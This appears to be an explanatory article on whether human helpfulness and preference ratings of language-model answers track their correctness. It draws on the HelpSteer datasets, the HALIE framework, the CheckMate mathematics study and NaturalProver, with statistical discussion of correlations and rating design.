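# Do human preference ratings of language-model answers track their correctness?

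## What do preference ratings and correctness ratings measure?

A preference rating is a person's report of how much they like, value or would choose a language model's answer. A correctness rating is a person's score for how free of error the answer is. Researchers collect both to compare models. Developers also use preference ratings to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices, then adjust the language model until it writes answers that the reward model scores highly. Whether this training also makes answers more accurate depends in part on how closely the two ratings agree. In *Evaluating language models for mathematics through interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked people with mathematical training to score three models' answers for helpfulness and mathematical correctness.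 The two scores correlated at r = 0.83, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relation and 0 means none. How strongly this result suggests that preference tracks correctness depends on what each score measures.

Suppose a student asks a model for the sum of the interior angles of a hexagon, with a reason. The model replies that the diagonals from one corner cut the hexagon into four triangles, that the angles of each triangle add up to 180 degrees, and that the total is therefore 700 degrees. The method is right, but the total should be 720. A student who wanted the method may still call the answer helpful, while one who only copies the total into a homework form gains nothing from it. A rater who follows the argument without checking the multiplication will call the answer correct, but may find it too long if they wanted only a number. Honest readers could therefore rate this answer as helpful,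 correct, both or neither, but only their ratings of correctness can be proved wrong, by doing the multiplication.

### How people record a judgement

One common format is a score on a labelled scale. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of 37,120 rated answers from the chip company NVIDIA. About 200 paid annotators worked on it, and each answer received five scores from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each number had a description. For example, a 2 for helpfulness meant that the answer helped in part but missed the user's overall goal. Annotators scored each answer on its own, partly to save labour, because comparing every pair of answers takes more judgements. Four answers to one request make six pairs, and ten answers make forty-five.

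The main alternative is the pairwise vote, in which a person sees two answers to the same request, usually with the models' names hidden, and picks the better one. A vote can also record how strongly the person prefers that answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later NVIDIA dataset, offered six choices, ranging from one answer being much better to the other being much better, and a seventh for when neither answer is valid. Without that seventh choice, a vote can produce a winner even when both answers are wrong, so a win may mean only that one answer was better than the other.

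Some designs mix the formats. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) kept the five scales but had annotators score two answers to the same request one after the other, so that a large difference between the answers would produce a large gap between their scores.

The thumbs-up button in a chat product is the crudest rating format. It collects one bit about one answer, only from users who choose to click, and they aren't told what a thumbs-up means. They may click because the answer is correct, because they like its tone, or just because it came quickly.

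These formats need not agree. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that people often form a preference only when asked for it. In older experiments, people chose option A over option B and then rated B higher on a scale. They also chose differently after reading of a "90% survival rate" than after reading of a "10% mortality rate", which is the same information. Ghafouri and colleagues expect people to have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better than the other, and they attribute most of the problem to requests that are ambiguous, unfamiliar or value-laden. Preferences between answers to mathematics questions are probably more stable, though preferences between two proofs with different flaws might not be.

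### Rated and checked correctness

Correctness ratings and preference ratings are both numbers that someone enters after reading an answer. Checked correctness comes from something other than the rater's impression. For the hexagon, a single multiplication is enough. Other answers may be checked against a known answer, by a test that runs a piece of code, by an expert who goes through the argument line by line, or by a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof.

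Designers of rating schemes know that a correctness rating can differ from an answer's actual correctness. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to record their confidence alongside each correctness score, with the lowest level reserved for cases where they could not verify key information. A top score given at that level means little more than that the annotator saw nothing wrong. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues let annotators search the internet to check facts, forbade them to consult language models, and required a relevant degree for science and mathematics questions. Such rules make rating more like fact-checking, but the result still depends on what the annotator thought to look up. In an earlier version of the mathematics study, under the same title, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that participants who did not already know how to solve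 a problem may have misjudged whether the model had solved it.

Researchers often use the same word for a human rating and a benchmark score. In the HelpSteer paper, "correctness" first means the score from 0 to 4 that annotators gave each answer. When Wang and colleagues test a model trained with that data, "correctness" means its result on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with known true and false options. "Helpfulness" similarly changes from a human score to a score out of ten that OpenAI's GPT-4 gives to answers on the MT Bench question set. Anyone who quotes a finding about "helpfulness and correctness" from such a paper has to check whether it concerns two human ratings, or a model's rating and a score based on an answer key.

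Answer keys also contain errors. MT Bench has 80 questions, and for the 30 in mathematics, coding and reasoning, the GPT-4 judge compares a model's answer with a reference answer that GPT-4 itself wrote. Wang and colleagues found that 13 of these reference answers were wrong. They had a newer version of GPT-4 write replacements and verified them by hand. Under the old key, a model that solved one of those 13 problems would have lost marks for its correct answer.

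### Correlations, votes and levels

Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. If x stands for the correctness score of each answer, y for its helpfulness score, and x̄ and ȳ for the two averages, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

An answer adds to the top of the fraction if it is above average on both scores or below average on both, and subtracts if it is above on one and below on the other. The bottom of the fraction keeps r between −1 and 1. Three answers with correctness scores of 2, 4 and 6 and helpfulness scores of 1, 2 and 3 give r = 1, even though each helpfulness score is half the correctness score. A high r means that the two scores rise together. It doesn't show whether raters found most answers helpful or whether the two scores were ever equal.

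Rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Spearman's rho, the usual version, applies the formula for r to each answer's rank instead of its score. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 set against scores of 1, 2 and 6 give a rho of 1 and an r of 0.94, because the two sets have the same order but different spacing. Rank correlation suits rating scales well, since nobody has shown that the step from "several serious errors" to "one serious error" is as large as the step from "one minor error" to "none".

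Votes have to become scores before anyone can correlate them with anything. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competing model a strength s and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Sides of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives the stronger side a 73% chance. Leaderboards usually report strengths on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In March 2024 the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which is based on votes by website visitors, had one version of GPT-4 at 1251 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet at 1190, according to figures that Wang and colleagues reproduce. Ignoring ties, that 61-point lead means a 59% chance of winning a vote.

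The formula uses only the difference between two strengths, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on votes therefore makes the same predictions if its scores are shifted by any amount that depends only on the request. This means a score of 3 for an answer to one request can't be compared with a score of 5 for an answer to another, whereas "no errors" means much the same across requests. Correlating vote-based scores with correctness therefore requires comparing answers to the same request or comparing whole models.

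Comparing models rather than individual answers can change the result. Suppose model A writes two answers, one rated 5 for correctness and 3 for helpfulness, the other 3 for correctness and 5 for helpfulness. Model B also writes two, one rated 3 for correctness and 1 for helpfulness, the other 1 for correctness and 3 for helpfulness. Model A averages 4 on both scores and model B averages 2, so the more helpful model is also the more correct one. But across all four answers, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness is 0, and within each model the more correct answer is the less helpful one.

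Published comparisons of leaderboards use overall scores for each model. Wang and colleagues compared the Arena ratings of ten models with their MT Bench scores from the newer GPT-4 judge and found that a linear fit had an R² of 0.819, or an r of about 0.90. The rho for the same ten models is 0.87. Both correlations are high, but they don't measure how often voters picked the better of two particular answers.

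### The HALIE framework

In 2022, most tests of language models graded a model's output without involving a user. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) proposed Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation (HALIE), a way to evaluate what happens when a person works with a model over several exchanges. HALIE sorts every metric along three dimensions.

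A metric's target is either the final output or the whole process, meaning the record of everything the user typed and clicked and everything the system returned. Its perspective is first-person if the judgement comes from the user who did the work, and third-party if it comes from an outside grader or an automatic calculation. Its criterion is either quality or preference. Lee and colleagues describe quality metrics as tending to be objective, and give accuracy, fluency, helpfulness and edit distance (how much a user changed the model's text) as examples. Preference metrics are "attitudinal", tend to be subjective, and include enjoyment and satisfaction.

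Three dimensions with two options each give eight combinations. An ordinary benchmark covers only one of them, the quality of an output as judged by a third party. Lee and colleagues built five tasks (social dialogue, question answering, crossword puzzles, text summarisation and writing metaphors) and chose metrics to cover all eight.

| Target | Perspective | Criterion | Example metrics from Lee and colleagues |
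|---|---|---|---|
| Process | First person | Preference | Enjoyment (crosswords), willingness to use the chatbot again (dialogue) |
| Process | First person | Quality | Helpfulness (question answering, crosswords) |
| Process | Third party | Preference | Number of queries (crosswords) |
| Process | Third party | Quality | Number of queries (question answering), edit distance (summarisation) |
| Output | First person | Preference | Satisfaction (metaphors), interestingness (dialogue) |
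| Output | First person | Quality | Fluency (question answering), specificity (dialogue) |
| Output | Third party | Preference | Interestingness (metaphors) |
| Output | Third party | Quality | Accuracy (question answering, crosswords) |

Perspective and criterion are separate in this scheme. A third-party reader can dislike a certain kind of story and still think a particular one is good, giving a judgement of low preference and high quality.

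The number of queries appears in the table twice, under different criteria. Lee and colleagues use it to measure efficiency in a quiz, because a user who needs fewer queries has reached the answer with less effort. But a crossword is also a pastime, so there they take a large number of queries as a sign that the user liked engaging with the model.

Lee and colleagues accept that some metrics reflect both quality and preference when what people prefer matches the quality being measured. In their full list of metrics, they label interestingness in dialogue as "quality/preference". They classify ease of use in question answering as preference in their overview but as quality in the full list. This may be a mistake, but it is an easy one to make, because a system that is easy to use is better in one respect and also more enjoyable.

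### Where helpfulness belongs

Lee and colleagues treat helpfulness as a quality metric. Their full list includes it in four of the five tasks, always as a first-person judgement of the quality of the process. The mathematics study by Collins and colleagues borrowed this framework but classified its scales differently. In the 2023 version, they explain that they selected perceived helpfulness and mathematical correctness so as to have one "preference" metric and one "quality" metric, as Lee and colleagues define them. Correctness is plainly the quality metric, which leaves helpfulness as the preference metric. Yet in their introduction, Collins and colleagues call both of them "quality measures".

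The study correlated two quality metrics, according to the classification it cites. Neither score recorded enjoyment or satisfaction, so interpreting r = 0.83 to mean that people like what is true depends on the change of label. The participants did state a preference in the ordinary sense when they ranked the three models as assistants at the end of the study, but the correlation doesn't include that ranking.

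There is still some case for calling helpfulness a preference. Participants rated it on a five-point survey scale, and there is no answer key to check their ratings against, as there is for quiz accuracy. But perceived helpfulness is best understood as a person's estimate of how much better they do with the model than without it. Lee and colleagues could measure that difference directly in the question-answering task, because every participant answered half of the questions unaided. Like a correctness rating, a helpfulness rating is an opinion about something real that the rater can get wrong, but researchers seldom check it, as with preferences.

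The two studies also worded their questions differently. At the end of a quiz, Lee and colleagues asked participants how helpful access to the assistant had been compared with having no access, and told them to disregard its fluency. Collins and colleagues asked how much each answer would help someone trying to solve the problem. They told participants who could already solve it to imagine themselves as undergraduates seeing it for the first time. The quiz-takers were therefore judging their own past experience, while many of the mathematicians were predicting how helpful an answer would be to someone else, and could rate it highly without needing it themselves.

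Under these definitions, a correlation between helpfulness and correctness supports the fairly narrow claim that people who judge an answer correct also tend to judge it useful for the task. Testing whether people prefer correct answers requires asking them to choose between answers or rate how much they like each one.

### When the definition includes correctness

Other researchers include correctness in their definition of helpfulness. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) reproduces the instructions for a comparison task on Amazon's crowd-work site. The instructions define helpfulness as how well an answer "directly and correctly addresses" the question, stays on topic and gives useful information. A worker who follows them cannot rate a clearly wrong answer as fully helpful.

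The three NVIDIA datasets also made correctness part of the preference rating, in stages. For the first, Wang and colleagues asked annotators how useful and helpful the answer was overall, and proposed in the paper that one can assess helpfulness through correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For the second, they described helpfulness to annotators as an "overall quality rating". For the third, they defined it as a rating that "accounts for all other axes", and listed correctness first among those axes. They also required each annotator's pairwise vote to agree with the two helpfulness scores, and to be "much better" when the scores differed by two points or more. The instructions therefore linked correctness to the vote through the helpfulness score.

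Correctness ratings in these datasets also partly measure helpfulness. The correctness scale covers completeness, so "correct" means something close to "does what the user asked". In one worked example that Wang and colleagues gave their annotators, the user asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. The first sample answer only repeats the passage's opening sentence, which says that blue light is naturally present in light, including sunlight. The answer contains nothing false, but it receives 1 out of 4 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness because it leaves out almost everything the user asked for.

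In HelpSteer3-Preference, even the weight of an error depends on the user's purpose. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user asking who won the 2024 European football championship. One answer correctly names Spain but gets the date and city of the final wrong. Another gets the date and city right but names England. Annotators should rank the first answer higher, despite its two mistakes, because the user wanted to know the winner. This advice is sensible, but it makes their ranking for correctness partly a ranking for usefulness.

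Correctness and helpfulness ratings don't always match. In a sample item from Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer2, the user provides a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets the full 4 for both correctness and helpfulness. A second answer, which says the same in a complete sentence, gets 4 for correctness but 3 for helpfulness, presumably because the user had asked for one word.

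Instructions may shape votes too. Annotators for another NVIDIA dataset wrote short reasons for their choices. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that only 5.9% of those reasons mentioned style, although earlier studies had found that style sways both human and machine judges. The paper attributes this to its guidelines, which told annotators to focus on substance. But annotators who were told that style should not count may simply have avoided citing it, even when it influenced them. Either way, a trained annotator's vote and a casual website visitor's vote are different measurements.

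UltraFeedback, another dataset for training reward models, divides the criteria differently. It has separate scores for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness (*How Humans Help LLMs*, 2025), so an answer can in principle score low on truthfulness and high on helpfulness. But GPT-4 gave those scores, so they aren't direct evidence of how people judge answers.

Raters who are given no definition of the quality they are rating supply their own. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to a second and actionable to a third. A rater who wants information will probably give lower scores to answers with errors, while one who wants support may hardly notice the errors. If their scores are pooled, the resulting correlation with correctness describes neither rater. Asking the same raters again does not reveal the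 problem, because each can apply their own definition consistently.

A little algebra shows how much correlation a definition can create by itself. Suppose a rater forms the helpfulness score H as a weighted average of correctness C and other merits U, such as clarity and fit to the request:

H = wC + (1 − w)U

Suppose also that C and U are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Then the correlation between H and C is w / √[w² + (1 − w)²], which is 0.71 when correctness gets half the weight and 0.83 when it gets 60%. The second figure matches the mathematicians' correlation by coincidence, and Collins and colleagues did not tell anyone to count correctness towards helpfulness. Still, raters who gave correctness a moderate weight when scoring helpfulness could produce a correlation that large. The problem is more serious in HelpSteer2, where annotators had to give an overall quality rating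 and the two scores correlated at 0.94. Part of that correlation comes from the guidelines themselves.

Helpfulness ratings can still reasonably include correctness, since someone who asks for the dose of a medicine or the proof of a theorem has little use for a false answer. But when raters are told to reward correctness, their helpfulness scores are not independent evidence that people value it. Comparing the scores with an answer key avoids this circularity, because the raters still have to find out which answers are true. The correlation then measures whether raters noticed the errors and how heavily they counted them.

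## How closely did helpfulness follow correctness when mathematicians rated model answers?

Collins and colleagues collected the ratings that gave the correlation of r = 0.83 between 7 and 24 April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2024. Volunteers tried to prove undergraduate theorems with help from three OpenAI models, InstructGPT (an early instruction-following model) and the chat models ChatGPT and GPT-4. All three are now several generations old, and the result dates from a time when the best models still made elementary mistakes.

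### How the sessions worked

The team built a website called CheckMate to run the study. They took 54 problems from ProofWiki, an online collection of proofs, with nine each from linear algebra, number theory, probability theory, algebra, topology and group theory. One problem was to prove that the arithmetic mean of some positive numbers is at least as large as their geometric mean. Each volunteer chose a topic and worked on a different problem with each model. The site shuffled the order of the models and hid their names. A conversation could last up to 20 exchanges and ended when the volunteer had enough help or gave up.

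Volunteers chose what to ask. In more than 90% of their first queries, they asked for a definition, asked a general question about the mathematics involved, asked for a single step, or pasted in the whole problem. Later queries included corrections and requests for reasons. An "answer" in this study is therefore often much smaller than a proof. A definition of a Hall subgroup and a failed attempt at a whole theorem each count as one answer.

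Some features of the set-up probably affected the scores. The models saw only what volunteers typed, and some volunteers didn't realise they had to supply the problem themselves. Answers were limited to 512 tokens (word fragments), so a few volunteers had to type "continue" when a model stopped midway. The models' hidden instructions described the user as a professional mathematician, but volunteers judged the answers from an undergraduate's point of view. Two of the 54 problem statements contained mistakes. Collins and colleagues left them in and saw no significant difference in how people behaved, because experienced volunteers tended to correct the statements in their heads.

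The volunteers were unpaid and ranged from undergraduates to professors. Collins and colleagues recruited them through a mailing list at Cambridge's mathematics department, an online forum for users of the proof checker Lean, and friends at other universities. The team received 25 entries containing 261 answers. The average entry covered 3.1 problems, with about 3.4 queries on each. To protect privacy, the team did not record who took part, so the 25 entries may come from fewer than 25 people.

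### The two scales

Before each conversation, volunteers rated how confident they were of solving the problem alone. Once the conversation was over, they went back through it and scored every answer for both correctness and helpfulness. The correctness question asked how "mathematically sound" the answer was. The helpfulness question asked how much it would help someone solve the problem, and volunteers who already could had to answer as imagined undergraduates. Each scale had seven points, with these labels:

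| Score | Correctness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | N/A – this response does not contain any mathematical information | Actively harmful |
| 1 | Completely incorrect or nonsensical | Very harmful |
| 2 | Multiple critical maths errors | Somewhat harmful |
| 3 | At least one critical math error or multiple small errors | Unlikely to help, but unlikely to hurt |
| 4 | One or more minor errors, but otherwise mostly correct | Somewhat helpful |
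| 5 | One or two minor errors, but almost entirely correct | Very helpful |
| 6 | Completely correct | Definitely helpful |

Three of the seven helpfulness levels, 0 to 2, describe harm. An answer can probably harm someone's attempt at a proof only by misleading them, and a true but useless answer belongs at 3, the neutral point. Scores of 0 to 2 are therefore mostly for answers with errors, so the labels make low helpfulness scores likely to accompany low correctness scores. The two scores can differ more when correctness is high, since a completely correct answer can still be "unlikely to help".

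Other features of the labels also tend to lower the correlation. An answer with one minor error fits both 4 and 5 for correctness. "Actively harmful" is supposed to be worse than "very harmful", and "definitely helpful" better than "very helpful", though neither order is obvious from the words. Volunteers who read these labels differently would give different scores to answers they judged alike, and such random differences usually lower a correlation.

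Volunteers also received two slightly different descriptions of what to rate. Collins and Jiang wrote on the invitation web page that volunteers would score how much the text helped or harmed "you" in solving the problem, and whether it was correct "in response to your query". The rating form instead referred to helping "someone" and to mathematical soundness, without mentioning the query. A volunteer who remembered the invitation might give a true but irrelevant statement a lower correctness score, while one who followed the form would give it full marks.

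### What r = 0.83 means

Collins and colleagues found a correlation of r = 0.83 between correctness and helpfulness across answers from all three models. The correlation was also positive for each model separately. Before calculating the correlation, they removed every answer with a correctness score of 0, which means that correctness doesn't apply. Most of these answers were replies to greetings or thanks.

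Squaring r gives about 0.69, so a straight line predicting helpfulness from correctness would account for about 69% of the variance in the helpfulness scores. The rest comes from everything else that affects those scores, such as how clear an answer is, how well it fits the question and how each volunteer uses the scale.

When helpfulness is predicted from correctness, the typical error is √(1 − 0.69), or about 0.56, times the standard deviation of the helpfulness scores. If that standard deviation were 1.7 points, similar to many of the values Collins and colleagues report for individual topics, the prediction would typically miss by about one point. If we knew that an answer was almost entirely correct, we could then say that it was probably helpful, but not whether it was "somewhat" or "very" helpful.

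If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a correlation of r = 0.83 would mean that the more correct of two randomly picked answers had an 81% chance of also being the more helpful one. The formula is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. This figure is only illustrative, because real scores from 1 to 6 contain many ties. It also covers all pairs, including those in which one answer is nonsense and the other perfect. For two answers of similar correctness, the chance would be closer to a half.

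### How precise the figure is

With only 261 answers, chance alone could have moved the correlation up or down. Collins and colleagues give no interval around it, but a standard method provides an illustrative one. The method converts r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n independent observations. For r = 0.83, z is 1.19. With n = 261 the standard error is 0.062, and converting the limits back gives a 95% interval from about 0.79 to 0.86. The true interval would be slightly wider even on this assumption, because the answers with a correctness score of 0 are not part of the calculation.

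However, the ratings are not independent, because each volunteer rated about ten answers on average, and those ratings share that person's standards, chosen topic and often a single conversation. If each of the 25 entries counted as only one observation, the opposite extreme, the standard error would rise to 0.21 and the illustrative interval would run from about 0.65 to 0.92. Counting each of the roughly 78 conversations once gives about 0.75 to 0.89. The correct width depends on how similar the ratings within an entry are, but both of these intervals and the one that assumes independence lie well above zero. Correctness could still account for anywhere from less than half to more than four fifths of the variance in helpfulness.

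Other researchers could investigate this further, because Collins and colleagues released the conversations and ratings as a dataset called MathConverse. According to the *CheckMate* code repository, the dataset includes both scores for each answer, the volunteer's stated confidence and mathematical background, and a random identifier for each participant's round of interactions. An analyst could use these to calculate the correlation separately for each round, which would remove the differences between generous and harsh raters that remain in the published figure. They could also check whether the correlation changes when volunteers are confident that they could solve the problem themselves.

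### Averages by topic

Each cell below gives an average correctness score followed by an average helpfulness score, from the tables that Collins and colleagues published.

| Topic | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.00 / 4.00 | 4.56 / 3.56 | 3.71 / 3.14 |
| Group theory | 1.77 / 1.85 | 4.00 / 3.56 | 3.83 / 3.50 |
| Linear algebra | 3.11 / 2.78 | 5.29 / 5.24 | 5.65 / 5.47 |
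| Number theory | 3.16 / 2.21 | 3.55 / 3.25 | 3.15 / 3.54 |
| Probability theory | 3.61 / 2.94 | 4.20 / 3.44 | 4.88 / 4.33 |
| Topology | 4.50 / 3.75 | 4.73 / 3.91 | 5.62 / 4.88 |

Average helpfulness and average correctness correlate at about 0.92 across the 18 cells, counting each cell equally. This is higher than the correlation for single answers, as expected, because averaging smooths out many of the quirks of individual answers and raters.

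Number theory is the clearest exception. GPT-4 averaged 3.15 for correctness and 3.54 for helpfulness, and helpfulness was higher than correctness in only one other combination of model and topic. The two scales aren't equivalent, so comparing GPT-4 with the other models is more informative. InstructGPT had almost the same correctness in number theory, at 3.16, but its helpfulness was only 2.21, on the harmful side of neutral. ChatGPT was rated more correct than GPT-4 but less helpful. GPT-4's flawed answers may have contained more that a student could use, but chance is also a good explanation, because each average rests on five or six problems and the individual scores varied by nearly two points or more.

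Small samples also explain some of the stranger results. InstructGPT has the highest scores for algebra, but they come from only two problems. All its algebra answers got exactly 4 for helpfulness, even though their correctness varied. Collins and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions about topics.

Volunteers who had finished a round saw all three conversations again and ranked the models as mathematical assistants, still without knowing their names. This produced only 15 complete rankings, five of them with ties. GPT-4 came first most often and never came last, and volunteers consistently preferred the two chat models to InstructGPT. The models' average ratings, with the six topics weighted equally, fall in the same order on both scales. GPT-4 averaged 4.5 for correctness and 4.1 for helpfulness, ChatGPT 4.4 and 3.8, and InstructGPT 3.5 and 2.9. So the model volunteers preferred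 was also the one they rated most correct. But three models can be ordered in only six ways, so the orders could match by chance. Each volunteer had also tried the models on different problems, so a model's place in the ranking may partly reflect an easy problem.

### The limits that the researchers acknowledge

Collins and colleagues call their sample small and MathConverse a preliminary dataset. They note that all the models came from OpenAI and recommend using more problems per topic. Because volunteers may have misjudged answers to problems they could not solve, the researchers suggest having outside experts evaluate the same conversations and having students who have not yet solved such problems use the platform.

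The main difficulty in interpreting the correlation is that volunteers may have misjudged some answers. The same person rated each answer's helpfulness and correctness, so r = 0.83 relates perceived helpfulness to perceived correctness. A volunteer who overlooked an error in an answer could have scored it high on both, and it would count as agreement. Recruitment also matters, because the volunteers came from a forum about formal proof. People who spend time there are probably quicker to notice a gap in an argument, and more bothered by it, than most students.

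### An earlier study with the reference proof in view

A year before CheckMate, in *NaturalProver*, Welleck, Liu and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge both the correctness and the usefulness of machine-written proofs. They also took their theorems from ProofWiki, but their raters were better placed to spot errors. The raters were 15 mathematics students at the University of Washington, who were trained and paid. They first saw each theorem with its published proof, and could skip it if they didn't understand it. They then read the machine's proof one step at a time.

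The systems were versions of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, further trained on proofs. Some versions also received the titles of relevant theorems and definitions, which came from a search program in one version and from the published proof in two others. The best version also chose among several candidate steps, favouring those that used the supplied titles.

| Version | Steps correct | Steps useful | Proofs correct | Proofs useful |
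|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training only | 28% | 26% | 13% | 20% |
| With titles from a search | 34% | 42% | 24% | 32% |
| With titles from the published proof | 26% | 40% | 24% | 35% |
| With those titles and a search over steps | 35% | 47% | 32% | 45% |

The students judged 32% of the best version's proofs correct and 45% useful, but Welleck and colleagues used different cut-offs for the two judgements. Students rated whole proofs from 0 to 5 on both scales. A proof counted as correct if it scored at least 4, meaning that it was "correct or nearly correct" and coherent. It counted as useful if it scored at least 3, meaning that it would make proving the theorem "substantially easier". The best version's average scores were almost equal, at 2.68 for correctness and 2.75 for usefulness, so much of the 13-point gap may come from the cut-offs rather than from proofs that were wrong but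 useful.

The usefulness scale also referred to correctness in its top two levels. A 4 meant that the proof was almost correct and needed only minor corrections, and a 5 meant that it was correct and could serve as a solution. A student following these labels could not rate a badly flawed proof above 3, however much they had learned from it. The labels therefore guaranteed some agreement between the scales, as with the NVIDIA datasets that define helpfulness partly by correctness.

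The judgements of single steps avoid both problems, because students said whether each step was correct and whether it would be a helpful hint. For the best version, students rated 35% of steps correct and 47% useful. The two percentages aren't fully comparable, because students judging correctness could also answer that the step was meaningless or that they couldn't tell, for instance because it made progress but depended on an earlier mistake. Those answers lower the percentage of correct steps without necessarily lowering the percentage of useful ones.

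Comparing versions gives better evidence that helpfulness and correctness don't always move together, because the questions stay the same. Supplying titles from the published proof raised the share of useful steps from 26% to 40%, while the share of correct steps fell slightly, from 28% to 26%. Students found that 23% of the steps written without titles repeated things the reader already knew, compared with 6% of those written with titles. A step that repeats an assumption can be true without helping the reader, while a step that names the right theorem can help even if it misapplies it.

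Collins and colleagues cite this study in support of their own finding, saying that correctness and usefulness are closely related in both. The whole-proof scores fit that description, since both averages were lowest for the version without titles and highest for the best version. But in *NaturalProver* more proofs were useful than correct, while in CheckMate average correctness was higher than average helpfulness in 16 of the 18 cells. The wording of the labels and the choice of cut-offs can produce either pattern, so neither study shows that models are in general more helpful than correct, or the reverse.

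*NaturalProver* also gives some idea of how noisy such ratings are. Where two or more students judged the same proof, Welleck and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.24 overall, with relatively low agreement on the broad questions of correctness and usefulness, even though the raters were trained and had a correct proof in front of them. CheckMate has no comparable figure, because only the person who held a conversation rated its answers.

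### Whether the figure holds for newer models

A brief literature search found no study that repeated CheckMate with models from 2025 or 2026. Even if people still judge answers as they did in 2023, the original correlation may not hold for these newer models, because the quality of the answers has changed.

How closely mathematicians' helpfulness ratings followed correctness varied enormously in 2023. William Hart, a number theorist on the CheckMate team, asked GPT-4 to show that 3 = √(1 + 2√(1 + 3√(1 + …))). The model treated the expressions under the successive roots as if they were identical. When Hart suggested working backwards one root at a time, it made "hopeless algebraic and numerical errors" at every attempt, Collins and colleagues report. The same model handled other problems well. Correlations tend to be higher when the data include both very bad and very good cases than when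 most cases are alike.

A textbook formula shows the size of this effect. If the spread of correctness scores shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, while the relation between the two scores stays the same, the new correlation is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Halving the spread of correctness ratings would reduce their correlation with helpfulness from 0.83 to 0.60, and quartering it would reduce the correlation to 0.35. On undergraduate problems that a model nearly always solves, correctness could therefore look almost irrelevant to helpfulness, even though a wrong answer would still be just as unhelpful.

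Ratings from a large university mathematics course show how this might happen. In *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (2026), annotators judged a model's replies to students' questions. They found 75.3% fully correct, but only 33.3% clear and concise and another 43.3% wordy but on topic. Even if every concise reply were correct, the correlation between being fully correct and being clear and concise could not exceed about 0.40, because most correct replies would still not be concise. The annotators agreed 92% of the time on correctness but only 62% on relevance, the scale that covered wordiness. Some saw extra detail as support and others as clutter. Volunteers in 2023 sometimes gave wordy answers lower scores for helpfulness, though concision and helpfulness are not the same.

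Harder problems would restore the spread in correctness. On the research-level proof problems in *IMProofBench* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 produced complete solutions to an estimated 49% and made no progress on 9%. Comparing strong and weak models would also help. In *GTBench* (2026), a set of graph theory problems, human experts scored GPT-5 at 81%, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B got 0% when given no worked examples.

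The published results of these two benchmarks concern correctness, so they provide no new correlation to compare with 0.83. In *IMProofBench*, scores for questions with a definite final answer correlated at only 0.51 with human grades for progress on the proof, so even two measures of mathematical success can agree less closely than the two CheckMate scores did. The two correlations come from different problems and scales, but a model can evidently reach the right answer without a good proof, or make progress on a proof and still get the answer wrong.

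In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who wrote one of the CheckMate team's case studies of GPT-4, describes using newer models in his own research. In his experience, GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4 at finding references, and GPT-5 Pro explained why some of his ideas could not work. In his two detailed examples, though, the main benefit was saving a little time, because he expected that he would soon have found the arguments himself. An undergraduate meeting the same problems for the first time might have found those answers far more helpful.

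## Why can a wrong answer help and a correct one not?

A correctness score covers a whole answer, but a reader may need only part of it. In the CheckMate study, one volunteer gave a GPT-4 answer 2 for correctness (multiple critical errors) and 4 for helpfulness (somewhat helpful). Collins and colleagues agree that the answer was full of mistakes, but it had the structure of a correct proof and named the Rank-Nullity Theorem from linear algebra. A student who hadn't thought of the theorem could take it from the answer, ignore the rest and write the proof.

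### When a flawed plan saves work

To prove a theorem, a student has to find an approach and then carry it out. Finding one can take hours and lead nowhere, while carrying it out is often routine for someone with training. A wrong calculation lowers an answer's correctness score, but the answer may still give a working approach to a reader who can redo the calculation.

William Hart's case studies of GPT-4 include an example. He asked for a proof that 1 + aⁿ = 2ᵐ has no integer solutions when n and m are greater than 1. GPT-4 began well. It noted that a must be odd, wrote a as 2k + 1, and expanded the power so that every term after the first two was a multiple of 4:

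aⁿ = 1 + 2kn + 4s

It then used this expression in place of 1 + aⁿ, losing a 1. Hart remarks that a human might miss the slip. Restoring the 1 gives 2 + 2kn + 4s = 2ᵐ, where the right-hand side is a multiple of 4. If n is even, the left-hand side leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so there is no solution. If n is odd, the left-hand side can be a multiple of 4 (a = 3 and n = 3 give 28), so the reader needs another idea, such as factorising 1 + aⁿ. The flawed answer therefore takes a competent reader about halfway. GPT-4 got no further, because it made a different algebraic mistake each time Hart asked again.

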